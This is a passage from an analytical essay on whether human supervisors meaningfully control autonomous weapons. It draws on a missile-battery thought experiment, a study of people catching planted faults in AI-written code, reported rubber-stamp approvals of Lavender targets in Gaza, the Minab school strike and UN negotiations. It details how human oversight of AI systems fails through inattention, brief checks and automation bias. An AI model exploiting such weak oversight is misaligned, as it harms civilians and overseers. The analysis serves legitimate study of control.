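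The table assumes that a ready supervisor catches 80% of wrong targets. The last column also assumes that the inspector initially considers it equally likely that the supervisor is ready (version A) or would never cancel anything (version B).

| Share of targets that are wrong | Cancellations expected from a ready supervisor | Chance that she cancels none | Chance that she is ready, given a clean log |
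|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 67% | 40% |
| 0.01% | 0.04 | 96% | 49% |

A clean log is strong evidence that nobody was really supervising if 1% of the targets are wrong, but the inspector learns almost nothing from it if only 0.01% are. At that lower rate, the battery would have to carry out more than 37,000 attacks before a ready supervisor had less than a 5% chance of leaving a clean log. The more accurate the weapon, the less an inspector can learn from its log about the person watching it, and people tend to stop watching accurate weapons.

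Real errors may not be independent. One software fault could produce five wrong targets in an afternoon, and a supervisor who misread the first would probably misread the rest. The chance that a ready supervisor catches none of the five might then be close to 20% rather than 1.8%.

The calculation also changes if the inspector finds out what the targets were. In the original example all 500 were missiles, so the inspector cannot use the log to tell version A from version B. But suppose the battery shot down one airliner while the supervisor did nothing. A ready supervisor would miss one wrong target in five, so an inspector who started with even odds should still think there is about a 17% chance that she was ready. If the battery shot down three airliners on separate occasions and she did nothing each time, that would be much stronger evidence that she was not ready, because a ready supervisor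 would miss all three only 0.8% of the time.

A few cancellations in the log wouldn't prove that she was ready either. The operator in version D might cancel launches at random, and her log would make her look more conscientious than an operator who cancelled none.

### Planting wrong targets

A more direct test is to show the operator wrong targets on purpose. The battery's software could display the track of an imaginary airliner and announce an attack on it as usual, while preventing any interceptor from launching. Testers would record whether the operator pressed the button within ten seconds and whether the signal reached the launcher. They would also need to know how often she cancelled attacks on real missiles.

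| Version | Cancels planted airliners | Cancels real missiles | Does a cancel signal reach the launcher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: attentive, working button | About 8 in 10 | Almost never | Yes |
| B: inattentive, working button | Almost never | Almost never | Yes, if someone sends one |
| C: attentive, dead button | About 8 in 10 | Almost never | No |
| D: attentive, too little time | At about the same rate as real missiles | At about the same rate as planted airliners | Yes |

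Very few tests are needed to tell version A from version B. An operator who catches 80% of wrong targets has less than a 1% chance of missing three planted airliners in a row, and about one chance in ten million of missing ten. Measuring her readiness precisely takes more tests, because even with 20 planted targets, an operator whose true rate was 80% could easily catch anywhere from 13 to 19.

Dissanayake and colleagues studied 36 people supervising an AI that wrote computer code. Each participant completed six short tasks. In two of them, the researchers planted a fault in the AI's code that the automatic checks did not detect. They had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. In most of the failures, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. An inspector therefore couldn't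 establish an operator's readiness by asking her whether she was paying attention.

Watching the operator might not help much either. The researchers recorded where people looked and measured their heart rate and breathing, but none of this reliably showed who would find the fault. Those who found it spent almost twice as long on the task as the others, and more of that time without typing. They were probably reading and thinking, and an operator who sits still at her console may be doing the same.

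The planted targets have to resemble the objects that the weapon misidentifies. In the coding experiment, between 8% and 75% of people fixed a hidden fault, depending on the task. An operator who catches ten obvious airliners might still miss an aircraft that looks like a missile on her screen, as the Tornado did in 2003. Tests during quiet hours are also weak evidence of how she would perform in a mass attack, but planting false targets during a real attack would be dangerous.

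Tests with planted errors measure whether a supervisor is ready to intervene, but some theories of control require more than readiness. An operator who reads a novel beside a perfect alarm would pass every test, because the alarm would sound for the planted airliners too. If control requires a judgement about each attack, the operator controlled attack number 212 only if they were paying attention to it, and a high score on other targets makes that likely but doesn't prove it.

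### What improves detection

Planted errors might also keep supervisors alert, but the evidence is mixed. Automatic checks caught some of the faults in the coding experiment. Participants fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task after one of these, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, but a reminder may wear off quickly. If so, an annual test would do little to keep an operator watching.

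Learning about their own mistakes may have helped people more. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how well their solutions had performed. The share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the rise.

Skill at the task also seems to matter. Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Horowitz and Kahn also found that people who did well in practice were less likely to change their answers on an AI's advice. In the comparison of cadets and civilians, however, neither practice scores nor knowledge of AI predicted who would follow wrong advice once the researchers accounted for group membership. A military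 therefore has more reason to train its operators to recognise aircraft than to teach them about AI in general. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards to ensure that users understand the particular system they work with.

Better displays can remove some errors that training can't. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the right page of the flight computer still missed the error on it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Showing how the machine reached its choice may also help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an AI agent's errors by reviewing only its outputs. An alarm for doubtful targets would direct the operator's attention, but Dekker and Woods warn that designers typically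 set such alarms to go off too early or too late.

People could also decide in advance which actions need their approval, as Baum and colleagues proposed with their escalation triggers. Yan tested a version of this with a third group. Before the simulated day began, these participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which put off most decisions until later, and then approved two-thirds of the doubtful actions when the assistant asked. They blocked only 40% of the seven doubtful actions, compared with 60% for the people who approved everything one at a time. Yan had added some participants to this group after random assignment ended, so the comparison isn't perfect. Still, it suggests that the usefulness of escalation triggers depends on how well people judge the actions referred to them.

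Giving each person fewer machines to supervise ought to help when several machines need attention at once. If one operator supervised four batteries and each signalled an attack in the same ten seconds, she would have two and a half seconds per target. Yan's results suggest that more time alone is not enough, since people given 50% more time per decision blocked no more of the doubtful actions. The operator also needs information to tell a wrong target from a right one.

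## Twenty-second approvals in Gaza: a human act without human guidance

The operator of the missile battery never acts. In Israel's war in Gaza, however, some officers say a person approved the target before each attack on a suspected militant whom a computer had marked. That person reportedly took about twenty seconds and often checked little more than the target's sex. If this is true, there was a human in the loop, but one with hardly any influence on whom the army killed.

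### What the officers described

The account comes from six Israeli intelligence officers whom Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, quoted without naming them. The article appeared in +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. Lavender was a computer system that gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to a militant group, according to the summary in Fortune (2024). Democracy Now! puts the number of people on the resulting list at up to 37,000. On the officers' account, an attack went roughly like this:

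1. Lavender scored people, and those above a cutoff became possible targets.
2. An intelligence officer checked a marked person and approved or rejected the target.
3. A second system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the list and signalled when one of them came home.
4. Someone estimated how many civilians a strike on the house would kill.
5. If the estimate was within the permitted limit, aircraft bombed the house.

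The second step was the only one in which a person had to check whether the target was a militant. An officer identified in the article as B. said the checks were more careful at first, but later "we only checked that [the target] was a man". The militant groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. B. spent about twenty seconds on each target, checked dozens a day, and claimed to have contributed "zero added value" beyond a stamp of approval. According to Common Dreams, the army did not require officers to find out why the machine had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence.

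The officers put Lavender's error rate at about 10%. That figure came from a manual check of several hundred marked people early in the war, after which the army approved general use of the lists. If the rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 of them did not belong to a militant group. At twenty seconds each, one officer could have checked the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, so neither 37,000 nor 3,700 is a count of deaths.

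### What the army answered

In a reply to The Guardian, which had published the same testimony, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using any artificial intelligence that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. The IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. It added that the database is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System ‘Lavender’ to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets*. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the IDF also rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people.

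The two accounts of the checks could both be accurate, because the army described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. A list can also contain people who are not yet "confirmed" even if confirming each one takes twenty seconds. But the accounts do contradict each other about the software, since a score for how likely someone is to be a militant looks like the prediction that the army says it does not make.

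The twenty-second figure comes from anonymous officers, whose accounts Fortune could not verify and the army disputes. Later work deals more with the steps around the approval. Human Rights Watch (2024) found data that the Israeli military had put online, apparently by mistake, from systems for tracking evacuations and projecting civilian harm. The population figures matched a ten-year-old census. If commanders relied on such figures, their estimates of civilian deaths may have been poor. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, points out that face recognition can establish who a person is but not whether the law protects him from attack, for instance because he is a civilian or too badly wounded to fight. Somebody has to judge that separately, and a check of the target's sex does not include that judgement.

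### An approval that the evidence could not change

Suppose B.'s account is accurate. The table shows what an officer who checks only each person's sex would decide about four invented people on the list.

| Person on the list | The officer's decision | What a careful reading of the intelligence would support |
|---|---|---|
| A man who fights for Hamas | Approve | Approve |
| A woman who uses a phone that once belonged to a fighter | Reject | Reject |
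| A man who has the same name as a fighter | Approve | Reject |
| A fighter whose wounds have left him helpless | Approve | Reject |

The officer gets the first two right and the last two wrong, and would approve all three men whatever the intelligence contained. The argument that this is not guidance then runs as follows:

1. The attack would not have gone ahead without the approval, so the approval belongs to the actual sequence.
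2. If we keep the officer's way of deciding the same and change only the evidence about whether a man is a fighter, the officer still approves.
3. So the approval does not respond to the most important reason for or against killing him.
4. A person guides an outcome only if the process behind her decision responds to such reasons.
5. So the officer contributes to the man's death without guiding the attack towards fighters and away from everyone else.

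The fourth premise comes from Fischer and Ravizza, but Hendrickx's causal control view seems to need something like it too. The officer influences each attack and pays attention while doing so, but pays attention to whether a voice is male. If that were enough for control, an officer who approved every target after checking the spelling of its name would also control the attacks. The causal view therefore needs to specify what the person must pay attention to, and the obvious answer is the considerations for and against the attack.

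Suppose the army moved the officer from in the loop to on the loop, so that each attack went ahead unless the officer objected within twenty seconds. The officer would listen to the same voices and object to the same women, and the army would attack the same men. The change would matter only if the officer fell asleep or left the desk. Replacing a veto with a required approval would make just as little difference. An attentive veto like the one in version A can save an airliner, but requiring this officer's approval does not help a man whom Lavender has misclassified as a fighter.

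The officer may still be to blame. B. knew how little the check covered, whereas the crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 believed a missile was coming at them. Approving someone's death without looking at the evidence is a serious failing in itself, even if superiors permitted it. The officer may therefore be responsible for the approval and the death that followed, despite having had almost no control over whether the victim was a fighter.

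### Does a brief check count for something?

A defender could point out that the officer did reject some targets. Suppose 1,000 people are marked, 100 of them by mistake, and 20 of those 100 are women. The officer rejects the 20 women, which leaves 80 mistakes among 980 approved targets and lowers the error rate from 10% to 8.2%. This is better than the random cancelling available to the operator in version D, because the officer never rejects a real fighter.

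By Fischer's test, the officer's decisions are weakly but not moderately responsive to reasons, because the pattern makes no sense as a way of recognising civilians. If being a civilian is a reason to reject a woman, it is also a reason to reject a man. The officer therefore has real control over whether women stay on the list, but this control is very narrow. Voice-recognition software could easily replace the officer here by rejecting the same 20 women, and the human approval would then make no difference.

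More time would give the officer more control only if the officer also had evidence to review and a rule that allowed acting on it. With ten minutes per target, an officer who had only a voice recording would just be more certain that the target was male, while one with access to the raw intelligence might notice that two men share a name.

### The people who set the cutoff

A better argument for human control in Gaza is based on decisions people made before the approvals. They chose the score above which Lavender marked someone, accepted an error rate of about 10%, and decided that checking a target's sex was enough. According to Abraham's sources, they also permitted strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant. People also decided where to attack. An officer quoted in the AI Incident Database said the army bombed suspects at home "as a first option" because that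 was easier.

Under the Delft theory, these decisions could amount to meaningful human control. The commanders wanted many targets quickly and the system supplied them, which meets the tracking condition. If the commanders knew the error rate and accepted that they would answer for the results, the tracing condition holds too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a weapon can be under control when the controllers' reasons are bad, so finding control here would not mean that the army acted well. It would mean that commanders cannot blame the software or the officer who approved the targets.

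The commanders, however, controlled only the error rate. They could make mistakes more or less common by moving the cutoff, but they could not tell which tenth of the list was wrong. The average can also hide how many of the last additions are mistakes. For example, if a strict cutoff marks 20,000 people and is wrong about 5% of them, and a looser one marks 37,000 and is wrong about 10%, the looser cutoff adds 17,000 people, of whom 2,700 are mistakes. Nearly 16% of the added names are then wrong, compared with 10% of the whole list.

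Miller's defence of a merely physical override is hard to apply here, because it depends on an attack that comes too fast for a sound judgement. An officer has time to read the file of a man asleep in his house. The army could reply that the man might leave before morning, which might justify hurry on a particular night, but officers could have checked his identity days earlier. It could also reply that it had too many targets and too few analysts, but it made that shortage worse each time it lowered the cutoff.

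So humans probably did have substantial control over the campaign, but not through the approvals. If the army had abolished that step and changed nothing else, the commanders would have had the same control.

### Human review in the Iran war

American forces relied on a different system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven combines satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data, and can recommend targets and the weapons to use on them. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the allies hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. By the White House's count, US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

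According to the official account, people made the decisions. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said in March that AI tools sift data so that "our leaders" can decide faster. Officers were supposed to review every target before a strike order. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that they had an "exceedingly small" window to do so, but gave no figure to compare with Lavender's twenty seconds. The pace of the strikes doesn't show how long each review took. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many reviewers can work at once, and planners had selected some of the targets long before the war.

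That seems to have been the case for a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards in the southern city of Minab. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual procedure for such a target. The target is on a list that Central Command maintains and military lawyers examine, and reviewers check it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images in detail. But a reviewer who sees only an old record has little reason to suspect an anomaly, and so little reason to request the comparison that would reveal one.

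### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school beside the compound. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The research group Airwars identified the same number of victims by name (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*). The building had once belonged to the compound but was fenced off from it some time between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images that The New York Times (2026) examined showed a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls painted blue and pink.

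Most of what is known about how the school became a target comes from unnamed officials. The New York Times reported that the coding Central Command received from the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as military. An analyst had noted the changes in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. CNN's sources said that the targeting platform displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

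Reports differ on Maven's role. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts. In October, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much, which, if true, is a case of automation bias. EconoTimes, which relays that report, adds that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site. These accounts are compatible if people failed to correct the database and Maven then recommended the site based on the uncorrected data.

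The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026, so it remains unclear who approved the strike, what that person saw and for how long, and whether Central Command used an optional procedure for checking the underlying intelligence. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building, not hit it by accident while attacking the base (Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). This finding is compatible with the outdated label, because someone can aim at a building they wrongly believe is military. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the investigators also judged US forces to have acted recklessly. Recklessness fits a failure to check better than a wish to kill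 children.

### Two places where the connection can break

An approval can respond to reasons only if the facts reach the file and the file affects the decision. In Gaza, on the officers' account, the file did not affect the decision, because nobody had to read the intelligence behind a name. In Minab, the facts certainly did not reach the file. Military experts told Albergotti that a target identified as a school would have been taken off the list, so the reviewers may have responded properly to a label that no longer matched the building.

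A slower review would have helped in Gaza if officers had used the time to read. In Minab, a conscientious reviewer could have spent an hour on the same outdated record and still approved the strike. But if CNN's sources are right about the warnings, the file did contain a reason to doubt the record, and officials went ahead anyway. The second connection would then have failed there too, among officials who outranked the officers approving strikes in Gaza.

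Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software that compares a target with recent images or public maps could well have caught the sports field. It would make the target file more accurate, but if reviewers can skip its warnings to save time, their approval would be no more responsive to the facts than before.

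## What the rules require: a power to stop, or a judgement about each attack

A rule on supervised weapons can require that someone be able to stop an attack, that someone judge the attack, or both. The main legal and policy texts combine these requirements differently.

### The American directive

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires both human judgement and a power to stop the weapon, but only the power to stop has to exist during the attack. Commanders as well as operators can exercise the "appropriate levels of human judgment", and they can do so beforehand. A commander who studies the airspace, sets the battery's rules and switches it on has made a single judgement covering all 500 attacks.

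The directive's other provisions mostly concern design. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily and have clear procedures for turning functions off. Operators must also act with appropriate care, so the daydreamer in version B breaks the directive, although her battery still counts as supervised. The battery in version D also counts as supervised, because the definition does not require that the operator have enough time to make a sound judgement.

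Supervised defensive weapons don't need a senior review if they defend against time-critical or saturation attacks, which leave a supervisor the least time to use her veto. This waiver covers only weapons that target equipment, but a computer can mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile, as a Patriot's did with the Tornado in 2003.

This wording may already be out of date, since the president's deadline for updating the directive was 3 September 2026. Just Security argued in July that the definitions needed an update rather than an overhaul.

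### The duty to cancel or suspend

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The protocol counts defensive violence as an attack too, so the rule can apply to an interceptor. Some important military powers, including the United States, Israel and Türkiye, have not joined the protocol. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, considers a similar duty part of customary law, which binds them as well. That version requires each side to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend such an attack.

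This duty is conditional. None of the four operators breached it during the 500 correct attacks, because there was never a reason to cancel. If the 501st target is an airliner, their positions differ:

- In version A, the operator sees the airliner and cancels, as the law requires.
- In version B, the mistake never becomes apparent to her, but only because she isn't looking. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians, so her side can hardly excuse itself by pointing to her inattention.
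- In version C, she does everything feasible at the console. Whoever neglected to test the connection may not have done.
- In version D, the mistake does not become apparent in time. Any breach is more likely to lie with the commander, who chose to rely on a ten-second check near civilian air traffic.

Article 57 does not explicitly require that someone always be able to cancel an attack. Armies lawfully fire artillery shells that nobody can call back. Finland's delegate made a similar point in the last week of the UN expert group's talks on autonomous weapons, saying that every weapon has a point of no return. The delegate added that an autonomous weapon's own software may be able to abort an attack after a human no longer can (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript).

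The comparison with artillery may excuse an army that can't recall an interceptor in flight, but it doesn't extend to a battery that stays on for months, because each new engagement could hit the wrong target. If airliners start crossing the area after engagement 500, the commander has time to switch the battery off before engagement 501. Norway relied on the duty of constant care to argue that a decision made before activation is sometimes enough but not always, because the law requires people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. In Norway's view, people must be able to apply their judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one. This seems the better reading for any weapon that operates for longer than its commander can foresee the conditions. It requires a way to stop the weapon, but not necessarily a person watching every launch.

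### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment"

The UN expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 the group drafted elements of a possible agreement. In the final week, Belgium reminded the other delegations that many had first wanted "meaningful human control" and had already given up the word "meaningful".

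The draft of July 2026 called for human judgement and control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists what this involved:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether an attack is lawful and ethical;
- limits on matters such as the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements;
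- an assurance that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission;
- an ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

The item on the chain of command concerns judgement, but somebody could make that judgement well before a launch. The ability to deactivate the weapon is a power to stop it, and a supervisor who never used that power would still satisfy the item. The draft therefore included both judgement and a power to stop, without requiring the supervisor to judge each attack.

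In the final week, the chair reversed the phrase to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the old order could suggest that humans must control the weapon continuously while it operates. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" before it could be read as a machine controlling itself. The British delegate had argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the control that lawful use may require. The word order therefore affects whether good software can count as part of the required control, as it can in the Delft theory.

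The chair's new text let humans exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined, "on the basis of the anticipated effects of the attack", that the use would be lawful. Pakistan read this to mean that a state could satisfy the paragraph by deciding in good faith beforehand that a weapon would behave lawfully, even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards. Its delegate distinguished *care*, a standard of conduct, from *capacity*, an ability to act. In these terms, the operator in version B has only capacity, and the operator in version C has only care.

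### "Can limit" or "limit"?

One measure in the draft was that those responsible for a weapon "can" limit its effects. The United States thought this too weak. Its delegate argued that being able to limit the effects is not enough to comply with the rules on attacks, because people must actually limit them where the rules require it. The ICRC thought the word "can" was deliberate. It took the measures to mean that users must be able to limit the effects and deactivate the weapon but need not always do so. Since this is a minimal requirement, it thought states should not treat the measures as optional.

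The American argument does not support a stronger veto, however. The delegation named three measures that are always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. It proposed measures to "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement" only "to the extent feasible", and qualified the deactivation of a weapon that no longer serves its purpose in the same way. In Geneva, the United States therefore treated judgement as indispensable but accepted that intervention is sometimes impossible. Yet its definition of a supervised weapon is based on the ability to intervene. The two positions are compatible if commanders make their judgements before they deploy the weapon.

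On 3 September the chair made a small change elsewhere in the draft that also favoured being able to do something over doing it. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, the chair said it was difficult to ensure that people understand a weapon, so the new text would ensure only that it "can be understood". A weapon with a clear manual could meet that standard even if no one had read the manual.

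### The Red Cross position

The ICRC told the expert group that humans must control a weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. It does not think the law necessarily requires direct human control over the weapon itself. A commander could exercise much of this control over effects in advance by restricting where, when and against what the weapon fires.

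The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two limits that don't depend on a supervisor's alertness. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships, because these don't become civilian objects the way a bus can. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but the weapon may strike after the bus has gone back to carrying civilians and is no longer a lawful target.

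The airfield battery would formally satisfy both limits, since its rules allow it to fire only at missiles. But a rule about what a weapon may attack doesn't help if the weapon misidentifies its target. The working paper also supports tests in realistic and variable conditions, and the draft's ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Those provisions apply more directly to version D, where nobody can correct a misidentification in time. If tests showed that the battery often mistook airliners for missiles, its commander would have to move it, close the airspace or find a way to give the operator more time.

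### When must a human judge?

Israel would let states exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits, the planning of a mission and the decision to activate it. It opposed the chair's wording partly because that wording might require a human determination each time the weapon is used. Mark Roorda similarly defends control through the targeting process. On this view, the four operators matter only as part of the commander's precautions.

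Ireland wanted people to keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system", although it specified in its proposal that this did not mean constant direct control. Singapore replied with an example very close to version D. An air-defence weapon may have only seconds to respond, and a human could probably not intervene meaningfully in that time. Singapore concluded that the requirement was unworkable. One could equally conclude that the supervisor does not control such a weapon while it fires, and that its use needs some other justification. Norway, which broadly supported Ireland, answered that the capacity is needed only when the law calls for a new judgement. Sri Lanka called "indirect" control a loophole that would let machines attack without real-time supervision.

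Others want a judgement tied more closely to each attack. Bangladesh asked for a human determination based on the circumstances and anticipated effects of the attack. Asaro and O'Connell are stricter still, requiring a human decision to start every attack.

The number of judgements required depends on what counts as *an attack*. If each launch is a separate attack, someone must make 500 judgements, and the commander's decision to switch the battery on is not enough. If a whole night of air defence is one attack, that decision might be enough. States could therefore agree to require a judgement about "the attack" and still disagree about whether the operator has to look at her screen.

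A limit on the number of engagements would avoid some of this difficulty. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted to restore that limit after the chair removed it, and Norway suggested requiring a new authorisation once the weapon reaches it. If the limit were 50, the airfield battery would need one authorisation to start and nine more to complete 500 engagements. If a daydreaming operator failed to renew the authorisation, the battery would stop. But a renewal can be as perfunctory as the 20-second approvals in Gaza that officers described, and the battery could make up to 50 wrong launches before the next renewal.

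### A requirement that varies with the weapon

Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, add a fixed minimum to their "if–then" rules. However much control a situation calls for, humans must perform three roles:

- As a *fail-safe actor*, a human helps to prevent a malfunction or misjudgement from becoming an unlawful attack.
- As an *accountability attractor*, a human meets the legal conditions for responsibility if a crime occurs.
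- As a *moral agency enactor*, a human ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, decides about people's lives, bodies and property.

Because nobody can fully predict how autonomous weapons will behave, the strictest forms of control apply by default. States can permit less strict control only by listing exceptions in an international agreement, and only if they are convinced humans will still perform all three roles. This stops a commander from lowering the standard because a situation is urgent, which Sri Lanka feared would happen if control depended on "operational context".

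A defensive battery that fires only at missiles would be a natural candidate for an exception that allows a veto instead of prior approval. But an exception that listed types of weapon would cover all four versions of the battery, and only the operator in version A performs the fail-safe role. The other three do not, for different reasons, and the operator in version D could not perform it however hard she tried. To exclude versions B to D, the agreement would also have to set conditions for the supervisor, such as a minimum veto window, regular checks of the cancel signal and tests with planted targets. The experiments on people who supervise machines suggest that a working button and an order to pay attention would not be enough.

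### Which versions would pass?

The table assumes that airliners sometimes cross the area and that the commander relies on the operator to spot them. Where a proposal is ambiguous, the verdict follows the reading its supporters gave.

| Requirement | Version A | Version B | Version C | Version D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American definition of a supervised weapon | Passes | Passes | Passes as designed | Passes |
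| Ability to deactivate the weapon, in the July draft | Passes | Passes | Fails, unless another switch works | Passes |
| Duty to cancel an attack on an airliner | Met | Probably breached | Met by the operator, perhaps not by whoever maintains the console | Probably does not arise at the console |
| Control through precautions before use, as Israel prefers | Passes | Passes if the commander had reason to trust her | Passes if someone had tested the connection | Fails, because the commander could have known that ten seconds was too short |
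| Judgement plus a lasting capacity to act on it, as Ireland and Norway prefer | Passes | Fails for lack of judgement | Fails for lack of capacity | Fails for lack of judgement |
| Control of the effects of each attack, as the ICRC prefers | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Human decision to start each attack | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

If the airfield were in an empty desert, the commander's earlier judgement might cover everything the battery was likely to encounter, and version D could meet the requirements that Israel, Ireland, Norway and the ICRC prefer. Version B might meet them too, since the operator would have little to notice. But the commander would still need a way to stop the battery if airliners began to arrive.

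### What states have agreed so far

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In the United Nations transcript of that day's session, the chair explained that the report defines the weapons it covers by what they can do, not by what their makers intended. A cancel button would therefore not be enough to take a weapon outside the definition, and neither would having a commander choose a broad class of targets, such as missiles, and leave the weapon to pick among them.

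The agreed text requires "control and human judgement" to ensure compliance with the law, as the chair later told diplomats (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript). The phrase kept its reversed order, with control before human judgement. Human Rights Watch welcomed this requirement in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) but complained that states including Russia and the United States had weakened the text. Austria regretted that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

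The governments that joined the consensus disagreed about what it meant. Türkiye declared before the adoption that control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control at every phase. Russia accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance but wanted each state to choose its own form of control. During the negotiations, Australia and Canada had opposed making the list of control measures compulsory in all circumstances, while Pakistan insisted that states could not pick and choose from it.

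The convention's members considered the report at their Review Conference in Geneva in November. By then, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Jurist reports that on 21 November the members failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, because the United States, Russia and other military powers opposed it. Instead, they gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules and repeated its call for "meaningful human control".

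The new mandate doesn't settle whether a supervisor must have time to judge a target, whether a commander's earlier judgement can replace hers, or whether someone must always be able to stop the weapon. The law of war still applies, including the duty to cancel an unlawful attack. But a government that reads the agreed text as Türkiye does could accept a battery that Norway would consider outside human control.
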